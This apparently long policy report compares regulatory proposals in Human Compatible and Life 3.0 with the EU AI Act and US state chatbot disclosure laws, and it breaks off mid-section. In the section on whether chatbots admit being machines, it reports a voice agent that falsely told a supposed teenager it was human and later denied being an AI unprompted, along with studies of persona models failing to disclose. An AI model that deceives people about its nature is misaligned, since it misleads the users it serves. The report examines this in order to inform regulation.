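# Regulatory proposals in Human Compatible and Life 3.0 compared with the EU AI Act and US state laws

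## What the two books asked of governments, and how to score it

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) are books for general readers about what artificial intelligence may do to human life and how people might keep control of it. Both appeared before any legislature had passed a general law on AI. The European Union adopted one, the AI Act, in 2024, and several US states, including California and New York, have passed narrower laws on matters such as chatbots, faked recordings and the largest AI models. Tegmark and Russell deserve some of the credit readers sometimes give them for calling for such rules in advance. But legislation takes up a small part of either book, and much of what they wrote about it describes laws that already existed or ideas they doubted.

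Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, with four others in 2014. The title Life 3.0 refers to the last of three stages of life. Bacteria change their bodies and behaviour only through evolution, humans can also learn new behaviour, and a third form of life could redesign its body as well. The book opens with a story about a company team that secretly builds a superhuman AI and first makes money by using it on Amazon's piecework site. Later chapters cover scenarios for the next ten thousand years, the settlement of space, the origin of goals and the nature of consciousness. Most of this material has little to do with legislation.

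Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley who has worked in AI for more than forty years and co-wrote a widely used AI textbook with Peter Norvig. He criticises what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. This works only if the objective is complete and correct, or if people can easily reset the machine. Russell wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's choices. Such a machine would ask permission, act cautiously when guidance is unclear, and let people switch it off. This proposal is for engineers, and Human Compatible discusses law mainly in chapter 4, on misuse, and chapter 10, on governance.

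### The law in *Life 3.0*

Tegmark discusses law in chapter 3, alongside software bugs, weapons and jobs. One part imagines "robojudges", programs that would decide court cases. The other, "Legal Controversies", is a few pages long and contains eleven questions, nearly all of which Tegmark leaves open. He asks whether the government should track everyone's movements so that a person framed by a faked video has an alibi, and who pays when a self-driving car crashes. He also asks whether, if a car may hold insurance, a computer may own property and then vote. He points out that a rich enough program could copy itself trillions of times and decide every election, but he doesn't pursue the point.

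Tegmark commits himself only to general proposals in Life 3.0. He argues that laws have to keep up with technology, and cites the two programmers behind the ILOVEYOU worm, which caused billions of dollars in damage. They walked free because the Philippines had no law against writing malware. He also says it is "probably a smart move" for more people who understand technology to go into law schools and government.

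Tegmark gives arguments about whether governments should regulate AI research but doesn't take a side. Some researchers opposed all regulation, arguing that it would delay useful inventions and drive the most advanced work underground or abroad. At a conference FLI held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Elon Musk argued that governments needed insight rather than oversight at that point, meaning technically capable officials who could follow AI's progress and steer it later if necessary. Musk also thought regulation could help a technology spread. Safety standards for self-driving cars, for example, would reduce accidents, which would limit public backlash and speed adoption. Tegmark adds that the most careful companies might favour rules that force careless rivals to meet their standard, though he names no such rule.

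Tegmark is much firmer about autonomous weapons. In July 2015 he and Russell published an open letter against an arms race in weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, and over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it. Russell makes the same case on pages 110–113 of *Human Compatible*. Both treat the issue as a matter for an international treaty, which neither the AI Act nor a US state could provide. The Act also does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. The scoring therefore leaves out weapons and Russell's call to expand the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime.

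### The Asilomar Principles

The closest thing to a programme in *Life 3.0* is a list of 23 principles in the epilogue, which came out of a conference FLI organised at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. FLI's team read the many reports on AI then in circulation and condensed the opinions in them into a list, which participants commented on before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the principles that interested them most, and a survey then measured support for each version of each principle. The final text included only wording that at least 90 percent of attendees accepted, which excluded some of Tegmark's favourites.

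A bar that high favours sentences nobody has a reason to resist. Five of the principles concern research, thirteen ethics and values, and five the longer term. Only three contain the word "must":

- The use of AI on personal data must not unreasonably curtail people's liberty (principle 13).
- Planning and mitigation must match the expected impact of AI's risks, catastrophic ones especially (principle 21).
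- Systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth must be under strict safety and control measures (principle 22).

None of the three specifies who must act, who checks compliance, or what happens after a breach. Principle 2 lists updating the legal system among the questions that should receive research funding.

Tegmark maintains that many of the principles "have real teeth", and that negating them shows this. Anyone who declares superintelligence impossible contradicts principle 19, and anyone who thinks research on existential risk is a waste contradicts principle 21. The principles therefore have content, since people hold the opposite views, but a court would need much more to apply them. Tegmark hoped only that the list would start more detailed discussions, and that these would lead to sensible policies. A few pages later he admits that he still doesn't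 have the answers.

In August 2018, the year after the book appeared, California's legislature adopted Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215, which expresses support for all 23 of the principles. A concurrent resolution records the opinion of the two houses. It needs no signature from the governor and places no duty on anyone.

### "No implementable recommendations"

In chapter 10 of *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell cites a World Economic Forum count of nearly three hundred separate efforts to write ethical principles for AI, and jokes about how many invitations he gets to governance summits. He thinks nuclear technology was simpler to govern, because the United States controlled it after the Second World War and a single international agency was at work by 1957, whereas control of AI is spread across companies and universities in many countries. He still sees some progress "around the edges",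 in rules on privacy, self-driving cars and explanations for automated decisions, and in a new Californian law against machines that pose as people.

Then, on page 251, he writes that there are at present "no implementable recommendations" to make to governments on maintaining control over AI systems. He argues that a regulation requiring AI to be "safe and controllable" would carry no weight, because the terms have no precise meaning yet. He adds that there is no widely known engineering method for making a system safe and controllable, so even a willing company would not know how to comply.

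That sentence applies only to control, the central problem of the book, and to the time of writing. Russell is more definite on nearer-term matters. In chapter 4 he suggests that everyone should have a right to "mental security", meaning a largely true information environment, and he thinks it should be possible to penalise people who fabricate recordings of others. Right after the sentence on control, Russell imagines that, a few years later, mathematics and working products have established his approach. At that point it might be feasible to require software to fit an approved design template before anyone sells it or connects it to the Internet, much as an application has to pass Apple's tests before it enters the App Store. Software vendors could propose their own templates if they proved that these met the requirements.

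The boldest regulatory scheme in *Human Compatible* depends on research that had not yet succeeded. Russell expects the industry to fight it in any case. Drug companies have to show in clinical trials that a product is safe and works, while the software industry's rules are, he writes, "the empty set". He hopes changing this will not take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

### What Russell asked of the Senate in 2023

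Four years later his requests were far more specific. In July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, Russell, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, put these demands, among others, to a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee:

- The government should license AI providers and register what it regulates, meaning software, hardware and possibly large training runs. He didn't think this need be onerous. A restaurant needs about ten permits, and some 50,000 new ones open in the United States every year.
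- People should have an "absolute right to know" whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.
- Regulations should prevent the depiction of real people in fictitious events, with an exception for good-faith satire.
- Researchers should have a legal right of access to systems that reach large numbers of citizens, so that they can measure manipulation.
- A system that behaves unacceptably should come off the market immediately, possibly with a fine for the provider. His examples include systems that copy themselves, break into other computers, defame real people or give guidance on biological weapons.
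- Providers should have a proven mechanism for terminating a system and all its copies, and a duty to use it under set conditions, such as self-replication.
- Congress should create an agency with the power to make rules, and governments should set up an international coordinating body.

The science had changed much less than the list. Russell conceded to the senators that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. There was also no accepted template for a safe design like the one for nuclear reactors. He had described the same two gaps in 2019 and inferred that there was nothing to recommend yet. In 2023 he drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that AI companies should have to show that a product meets safety criteria before they sell it, as makers of aircraft and medicines do, and he said "so be it" if that was not possible.

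Russell's second position is workable because it separates basic requirements from the larger problem of making AI safe. He told the subcommittee that the requirements on his list do not add up to safety. They are necessary for it, though, and a regulator can write them down without waiting for a theory of safe AI. It is debatable whether a ban on self-replication is worth much without such a theory, but the ban is at least specific enough for a company to violate. Russell also returned to the template idea in a stricter form, suggesting that computer hardware might one day run only programs that carry their own proof of safety.

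A law that licenses AI developers therefore matches the testimony but has no counterpart in chapter 10 of the book, where the template scheme and its conditions come closest.

### Sixteen ideas and their standing

This report classifies each idea by how the book's author treats it. He *recommends* an idea if he urges it. He *floats* it if he discusses it without endorsing it, even if he then argues against it. He *reports* it if he describes it as existing law. Page numbers refer to *Human Compatible* and chapters to *Life 3.0*.

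| Idea | Book and place | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems may not impersonate humans in certain circumstances | *Human Compatible*, p. 251 | Reported (California) |
| Robots should not look human | *Human Compatible*, pp. 124–126 | Recommended, as a design standard |
| A right to mental security | *Human Compatible*, p. 107 | Recommended |
| Penalties for making fictitious recordings of real people | *Human Compatible*, p. 109 | Recommended |
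| Rules against designs that manipulate preferences or cause addiction | *Human Compatible*, p. 252 | Floated, as a forecast |
| Software must fit a proven template before sale | *Human Compatible*, p. 252 | Floated, for a later date |
| Machines that let people switch them off | *Human Compatible*, p. 247 | Recommended, as a design |
| Government experts who monitor AI's progress | *Life 3.0*, chapter 3 | Floated (Musk's view) |
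| Planning for catastrophic risk, and strict control of self-improving AI | *Life 3.0*, epilogue, principles 21 and 22 | Recommended |
| Self-driving cars that hold their own insurance | *Life 3.0*, chapter 3 | Floated (the legal scholar David Vladeck's proposal) |
| Strict liability for whatever a machine does | *Human Compatible*, p. 216 | Floated; Russell argues against it |
| Robots as "electronic persons", liable for their own damage | *Human Compatible*, p. 126 | Floated; Russell argues against it |
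| No decision with serious effects on a person by machine alone | *Human Compatible*, pp. 127–128 | Reported (EU) |
| Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | *Human Compatible*, p. 128 | Reported (EU) |
| Judicial use of AI needs an explanation that a human authority can audit | *Life 3.0*, epilogue, principle 8 | Recommended |
| Machines as judges, with or without appeal to a human | *Life 3.0*, chapter 3 | Floated |

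Some of these labels required judgement. Russell predicts that there "will be" rules against manipulative design, though he plainly welcomes them, so "floated" is the closest label.

Six of the sixteen proposals count as recommended, but two of those are advice to engineers with no law attached, and two others come from the Asilomar list. Russell suggests a right to mental security but immediately qualifies it, because democracies have been reluctant, or constitutionally unable, to stop people from spreading false information on public matters. The clearest request for a statute in the table is for penalties for fake recordings, though Russell says only that it "ought, at least, to be possible" to impose them.

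### How the laws work

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is an EU regulation, so it binds people and companies in every member state directly. The EU's revised rules on defective products are a directive, which requires each member state to pass its own law achieving a set result by a deadline. An injured person will therefore rely on the national law that carries out those rules.

The AI Act sorts systems by the risk of their use. Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices. The next tier, high-risk systems, covers those used in a field that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, credit or policing, and those built into a regulated product, such as a medical device, as a safety part. Their providers have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and put the system through an assessment before it goes on the market. Article 50 adds disclosure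 duties, including for chatbots and deepfakes. Most remaining systems carry almost no duties under the Act.

The EU AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. All providers of these models must provide some documentation. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The California and New York laws on frontier models set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

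The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. In July 2026 the EU changed several of those dates through the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, largely because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The Omnibus also added some prohibitions.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
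| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with extra time for older systems to mark their output |
| High-risk systems in listed fields | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems as safety parts of products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

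In the United States, most AI legislation has been at the state level. A bill becomes law when both houses of the state legislature pass it and the governor signs it. The governor can also veto it, as California's governor did with the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but California's legislature has not overridden one in more than four decades, so a veto there is final in practice.

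New York's governor often signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes early in the next session. These changes, called chapter amendments, can replace much of the original. New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, went through this process, so the text that the two houses first passed doesn't show what companies must now do. Congress can also displace state laws with a federal one, which is known as preemption.

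### Four tests and four grades

An idea counts as *enacted* when a law passes four tests as of 5 December 2026.

- **Same duty.** The law has to demand what the author described. A duty to label a fake video is a different thing from a penalty for making one.
- **Same party.** The duty has to fall on the same people. Russell draws this distinction himself on page 109 of *Human Compatible*, where he notes that Germany's Network Enforcement Act penalises the platform that carries fake news and not the person who posts it.
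- **Binding.** Somebody must be able to break the rule and face a consequence. California's resolution on the Asilomar Principles fails here, although it endorses every one of them. So do the voluntary commitments that large AI companies made in July 2023, in which, as Russell pointed out to the Senate, they promised only to "give significant attention" to several kinds of unacceptable behaviour.
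- **In force.** The duty has to apply already. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are binding law with a fixed date, and until December 2027 at the earliest no company has to follow them.

*Enacted in part* covers a law that clearly takes up the idea but falls short on a test because the duty is narrower, falls on someone else or has yet to start. *Rejected* means lawmakers had the idea before them in a bill or draft regulation and turned it down by a vote, a deletion, a veto or the withdrawal of the proposal. *Never tried* means no bill or draft regulation containing the idea came before lawmakers. An idea that appears only in resolutions or voluntary codes still counts as never tried. Where the EU and the states treated an idea differently, each gets its own grade.

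A grade measures how closely a law matches an idea, not whether the book caused the law. Russell told the Senate that he had given the AI Act's early drafting team extensive analysis and had advised members of the European Parliament, but that advice may have differed from what he had published. The book could not have caused the laws that match ideas he only reported, because those laws came first. California's law on impersonation dates from 2018, and the EU's rules on automated decisions began to apply in May of that year, more than a year before *Human Compatible* was published.

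## Requiring machines to say that they are machines

Russell gives one sentence to requiring machines to identify themselves, in the governance chapter of *Human Compatible*. He reports that a new California law forbids AI systems to pose as people "in certain circumstances", and adds that this has some bearing on AI safety and control (p. 251). He doesn't name the law, describe the circumstances, or urge other governments to copy it. Four years later, in testimony to the Senate, he called for an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine.

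Russell also argues on pages 124–126 that it makes little sense to build robots that imitate humans, because being human will be people's main selling point to one another as machines take over routine work. He calls lifelike robots, considered as prototypes for products, "a form of dishonesty", because they bypass conscious awareness and appeal directly to the emotions. People could easily switch off and recycle a malfunctioning grey box, he argues, even one that protested, but would find it much harder to do the same to a machine with a convincing human face. He also worries about small children whose robot carers look human and appear to care about them. He suggests a body with four legs and two arms, like a centaur's, as a possible standard.

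A disclosure duty would not answer that objection, because someone can know that a robot is a robot and still be unable to switch it off. The two ideas therefore get separate grades.

Tegmark does not propose in *Life 3.0* that machines be required to identify themselves, and none of the 23 Asilomar Principles requires it. The book's opening story depends on concealment, since the secret AI earns its first money on a piecework site meant for human workers.

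### California's bot law of 2018

The law Russell meant is the California Legislature's *SB 1001* (2018), which the governor approved on 28 September 2018 and which took effect on 1 July 2019. Its central provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, binds anyone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California. The user breaks the law only if all of these are true:

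- The user intends to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity.
- The purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
- The deception is meant to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

A user who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable.

The law covers only bots used to deceive people about content, which makes it narrower than it first looks. If a bot poses as a saleswoman called Dana but describes a broadband contract accurately, the customer is misled only about Dana, and the seller can argue that it deceived nobody about the content. Schwartz (2019), a lawyer who reviewed the statute before it took effect, noted that it would also leave public-service bots largely unaffected, because they are unlikely to influence purchases or votes.

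Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) explains that an online account counts as a bot under the law if it runs automatically and a person is behind little or nothing of what it does or posts. The law firm gives a spam account on Twitter as an example. Twitter had no duty to find or label such accounts, because the law exempts companies that run online platforms.

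SB 1001 sets no fine of its own and gives individuals no right to sue. Akin Gump thought regulators and plaintiffs might try to use California's unfair competition law, under which public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation.

Assembly Member Lori Wilson tried to update the law for generative AI with California's *AB 410* (2025). The bill passed the Assembly, but a committee held it back on 29 August 2025, so the 2018 wording still applies.

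### Article 50(1) of the AI Act

The EU's rule applies regardless of intent. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is the company or public body that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The rule applies whether or not the system sells anything, so a chatbot that gives museum opening hours needs a notice as much as one that sells insurance. The rule also covers systems that were on sale before August.

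The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) came out on 20 July, thirteen days before the duty began. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably start from them. The guidelines count voice assistants, customer-service bots, companions, humanoid robots and robotic pets as systems that interact directly with people. They exclude spam filters, translation tools and AI tools that help an employee write to a customer, since in that last case the customer is still dealing with the employee. Giving an employee the ability to review a bot's messages is not enough to exempt a company from the duty.

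The notice must come no later than the first interaction. On the telephone it must be spoken, and a distinctive tone alone is not enough. Nor is it enough to put a line in the terms and conditions, call the system an "assistant" or state that it "uses LLMs". One prominent notice is usually sufficient, but the Commission also expects periodic reminders from companions, systems that deal with children, and systems that give financial or health advice. It also expects a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. Software agents that book, buy or negotiate for someone should also disclose whom they are acting for.

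The duty to answer a direct question comes from the guidelines, while the article itself requires only that people be informed. A company that gave proper notice at the start but later let its bot lie about being a machine could argue in court that it had complied with the article. The argument would be weak, because anyone who believed the lie would no longer be informed.

Article 50(1) has two exceptions:

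- **Obvious cases.** A provider needs no notice if the machine's nature is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission limits this to situations with almost no doubt left, such as a coding assistant sold only to professional developers or a character in a single-player video game. If children or elderly people are likely to use the system and would find its nature less obvious, the provider can't rely on the exception.
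- **Law enforcement.** The police may use an undercover AI agent if a law authorises it. A public hotline for reporting crimes must still identify itself as an AI.

A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone may complain to the authority that supervises the market. The rule also covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output.

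### Companion chatbots in New York and California

A companion chatbot simulates a continuing relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking personal questions and talking with users about their feelings. Most people know that it is software when they install it, so legislators were concerned that users would later forget.

New York's law took effect first, on 5 November 2025. The operator of an AI companion must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human. This opening notice is required only once a day, but the operator must repeat it at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The requirement applies even to users who already know. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 per day. The law doesn't cover systems that a business uses only for customer service.

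California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its general duty is weaker than New York's, because an operator must give notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise believe the companion was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI, and every three hours it must remind them and suggest a break. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's survey, also lists a protocol for mental health crises and a duty to block sexual content for minors. Unlike SB 1001, SB 243 lets an injured person sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* notes that operators will have further duties from 1 July 2027.

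California has already added a stricter law for children, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the law requires independent child-safety audits and allows lawsuits by children who suffer actual harm, or by parents on their behalf. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it also limits how long minors may talk to a chatbot and requires operators to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. Most of these provisions go well beyond disclosure. OpenAI supported the bill.

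### How many states have such a law

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, has the fullest count. Its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists sixteen enacted chatbot laws in fifteen states. Fourteen, each in a different state, require a notice that the user is not talking to a human. The exceptions are New Hampshire's law and the second of New York's two. The list predates the signing of SB 1119, which brings the total to at least seventeen. In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) counted eleven states in June, and the tracker adds Hawaii, Maine, New Hampshire and Utah.

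The laws differ most in how often the user must see the notice. The intervals below come from the tracker and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| Reminder during a long conversation | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for everyone | Colorado, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for everyone, hourly for minors | Connecticut, Georgia, Washington |
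| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Hourly for minors only | Hawaii |

MultiState gives only the three-hour interval for Georgia, and the tracker describes Oregon's as a reminder to take a break. Connecticut's law took effect on 1 October 2026. Oregon's and Washington's will follow on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

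National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) lists California, Maine, New Jersey and Utah as states with disclosure laws for commerce in general. New Jersey's law resembles California's SB 1001. Maine's 2025 law forbids businesses to use a chatbot in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they give clear notice. It requires no proof of intent. Utah's 2024 law requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose this if the customer clearly asks. In some sensitive cases, it requires members of licensed professions to disclose it without being asked.

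Gluck and Fryc were following 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, and Arizona's governor vetoed one that would have required a reminder every three hours. The US House of Representatives has passed the KIDS Act, which also contains a three-hour reminder.

### "Are you human?"

Suppose a company's voice agent phones a retired man to sell him a broadband contract. It speaks in a natural voice and introduces itself as Dana. When he asks whether it is human, it says yes. Suppose also that a woman has spent the evening talking to Leo, a character in a companion app, and that Leo also says yes when she asks the same question.

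| Law | Dana, on the telephone | Leo, in the app |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1001 (California) | Not covered | Covered only if the lie serves a sale or a vote |
| Article 50(1) (EU) | Breach | Breach |
| SB 243 (California) | Not covered | Breach if a reasonable person would be misled and there is no clear notice |
| New York's companion law | Not covered | Breach if the regular notices are missing |
| Utah's general law | Breach | Covered only as part of a consumer transaction |
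| Maine's general law | Breach, unless the company gave a clear notice | The same, if the app is a business |

California's best-known bot law doesn't cover Dana. It applies to online accounts, and its definition of "online" refers to public-facing websites, web applications and digital applications, which don't include an ordinary phone call. ETO AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025) reproduces the definition with the proposed amendments. The gap is odd because public worry about machines posing as people grew sharply in May 2018, when Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that phoned a hair salon and booked an appointment in a human-sounding voice. Other rules may still apply to Dana. The US Federal Communications Commission decided in February 2024 that AI-generated voices fall under the federal restrictions on robocalls, so the company generally needs the man's consent before it calls,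 but that decision doesn't cover how Dana should answer his question.

In the EU, the call from Dana's company breaks the rules before the man asks anything, because it should have opened with a disclosure. The provider of the voice agent is responsible for building in that notice. If the broadband company bought a finished agent, the provider is the supplier. If the company had the agent developed and launched it under its own name, the company is the provider. SB 1001 instead binds whoever uses the bot, which makes it easier to act against someone who uses a compliant product dishonestly.

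Utah's law fits the man's question almost exactly, because asking triggers the duty to disclose. But a duty that depends on being asked is weak, because he is less likely to ask if the machine imitates a person well.

The companion laws mostly regulate notices and contain little about a chatbot's answers. If the app told the woman at the start of the evening that Leo was not human, and repeated it three hours later, its operator can argue that the app complied with New York's notice requirement even though Leo lied in between. Minors have better protection. According to MultiState, most states with companion laws require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling minors that it is human or sentient. In the EU, the woman would have the same protection as a child, at least if the courts follow the guidelines.

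### What disclosure changes

Sellers have a commercial reason not to disclose that a caller is a chatbot. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received a sales call from either a chatbot or a person. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed its identity at the start of the call, purchases fell by 79.7 percent. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

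If four out of five buyers change their minds once they know they are talking to a bot, the information matters to them, which is the usual reason for requiring a seller to provide it. A company could instead take the result as evidence that disclosure scares people away from a good service. Sales fell less when the bot disclosed itself late in the call, a tactic Article 50 rules out. Customers with experience of AI also reacted less strongly, so the effect may have shrunk since 2019.

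People also cooperate less with a bot when they know it is one. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon, Soroye and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Each player's partner was a person or a bot, and the experimenters told some players the truth about which it was and lied to others. Bots were better than people at getting partners to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when the partners knew they were playing with a bot. Players remained prejudiced against bots even after many rounds with a cooperative one.

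Disclosure seems to do much less against persuasion. Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants saw a label saying that an AI had written it, some saw one saying that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it. These were short written messages, and a long conversation might work differently. But the result raises a problem for the part of SB 1001 that deals with elections, because voters who know they are talking to a bot may be about as easy to persuade as those who don't.

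### Whether chatbots admit it

Gros, Li and Yu (2021) collected over 2,500 ways of asking whether one is talking to a robot for *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, and tried such questions on Amazon Alexa, Google Assistant and a research chatbot. All three often failed to confirm that they were machines. Many of these failures probably happened because the systems misunderstood the question.

More recent failures have come from instructing a machine to say that it is human. In 2024 Lauren Goode and Tom Simonite of *Wired* tested a voice agent from the start-up Bland AI, which sells automated phone calls to businesses. They told it to call an imaginary 14-year-old patient on behalf of a dermatology practice, ask for photographs of her upper thigh, and tell her that it was human. The agent complied, and in later tests it denied being an AI without being told to.

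*Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (Diep, 2025) tested sixteen openly available language models in 19,200 trials, asking each to play a professional and explain where its expertise came from. The models disclosed that they were AI in roughly a third of first answers when playing financial advisers, but in fewer than 4 percent when playing neurosurgeons. Some small models disclosed this far more often than much larger ones, so disclosure doesn't seem to come automatically with ability. Developers can train models to disclose that they are AI, which is a good argument for placing the duty on developers, as Article 50 does.

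There has been little enforcement so far. SB 1001 has been in force for more than seven years without a prominent case, which is unsurprising because it requires proof of intent and gives victims no right to sue. Article 50(1) had applied for only four months by early December 2026. California's companion chatbot law will probably produce court decisions first, because injured users can sue.

### The free-speech objection

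In the United States, critics argue that a disclosure duty is compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, warn that a duty covering all bots could reach art and political comment. It could also threaten human anonymity, because enforcement requires the authorities to find out whether a suspicious account belongs to a bot, and an anonymous writer might have to reveal her identity to prove she is human.

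The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, fought an early draft of SB 1001 on similar grounds. That draft covered bots in general and would have made platforms set up a system for reporting them. The legislature removed both features, so SB 1001's narrow scope is partly a response to this objection.

For sales, I think the objection fails, and the Supreme Court's older decisions point the same way.

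In *Zauderer* (1985) the Court let states require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information that prevents deception. *Riley* (1988) is even closer to Dana's case. The Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money reached the charity, but it added that a state could require them to disclose that they were professionals, which is very similar to requiring a machine to disclose that it is a machine.

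AI companions are a harder case. A conversation with a companion such as Leo is not advertising, and a notice every three hours interrupts the product the customer paid for. But the operator can hardly dispute that the notice is true, and it doesn't have to endorse any opinion. A court might accept the first notice but question whether repeating it adds anything.

### Reminders and lonely users

Some researchers doubt that the reminders help. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026), in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, argue that people who seek out a companion chatbot generally know that it isn't human and become attached anyway. Repeatedly telling an isolated person that their confidant isn't real may deepen their distress. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, offer some indirect support. In their experiments,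 AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but people felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from an AI.

Defenders of reminders can answer that the comfort is worth less if it depends on forgetting what one is talking to. A three-hour reminder also reaches only people in very long conversations, who may most need a break. The European Commission recognizes the danger that people will ignore notices they see too often, but it recommends reminders where users may form emotional attachments. Neither side has much direct evidence, since the experiment with replies tested labels on single messages, not reminders over months of use. The case for one clear notice and an honest answer to a direct question is much stronger than the case for any particular reminder interval.

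### The grades

The rule that Russell reported on page 251 of *Human Compatible* is rated *enacted* for both the EU and the states. He was describing California's SB 1001, so California meets the tests for that rating by definition. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act goes further because it doesn't require proof of intent, isn't limited to sales and votes, and carries a substantial fine. Apart from its exceptions for obvious cases and police work, it comes close to the absolute right to know that Russell requested in 2023, and most Americans have no protection as broad.

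Russell's advice that robots should not look human is classed as *never tried*. Some state laws restrict chatbots that imitate human emotions, but those laws cover conversation, and Russell was writing about bodies and faces. The EU's guidelines treat a realistic appearance as a reason to require disclosure. A company may still sell a robot nurse with a convincing human face, as long as the patient knows that it is a robot.

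## Penalties for fake recordings of real people

In chapter 4 of *Human Compatible*, Russell predicts that almost anyone will soon be able to produce a convincing video of a senator taking a bribe from a cocaine dealer. Software can also tailor false messages to each reader and run millions of fake accounts to spread them. In response, he proposes a right to mental security, meaning the right to live in a largely true information environment (page 107).

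Russell models his proposed right to mental security on article 3 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which promises everyone security of person. Article 19 is an obstacle because the freedom to impart information through any media also covers people who lie. Russell thinks democracies have naively trusted that the truth will win, but he calls their fear of government control over speech justified. He also notes that the United States may be constitutionally unable to stop false statements on public matters.

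Most of the remedies Russell suggests need no new offence. Fact-checkers could have professional qualifications and licences, as notaries do. Websites could make lying expensive, as some hotel sites already do by accepting reviews only from guests who paid for a room. He is warier of penalties imposed by a regulator, since "no one wants a Ministry of Truth", but he still suggests one. Because many countries and US states forbid people to record a telephone call without permission, he argues that it should at least be possible to penalise people who create fictitious audio and video recordings of real people (p. 109).

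The comparison with telephone calls partly answers the worry about a Ministry of Truth. A court applying a recording law decides only whether someone recorded the callers without permission, not whether the callers told the truth. Similarly, a court could find that a video of a senator was fabricated without deciding whether the senator is corrupt. But recording laws protect private conversations, while a fake video of a senator is usually a comment on politics, the kind of speech that American courts protect most strongly. *Human Compatible* also makes no exception for satire; Russell added one only in his Senate testimony.

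*Life 3.0* contains no such proposal, only Tegmark's question about alibis for people framed by a faked video.

Lawmakers can require labels on fake recordings or punish the people who make them. Russell proposes punishment, but the EU has relied mainly on labels.

### Marks and labels in the AI Act

If an advertising agency uses an image generator to show a film star drinking a brand of coffee, Article 50 of the AI Act imposes one duty on the company that provides the generator and another on the agency.

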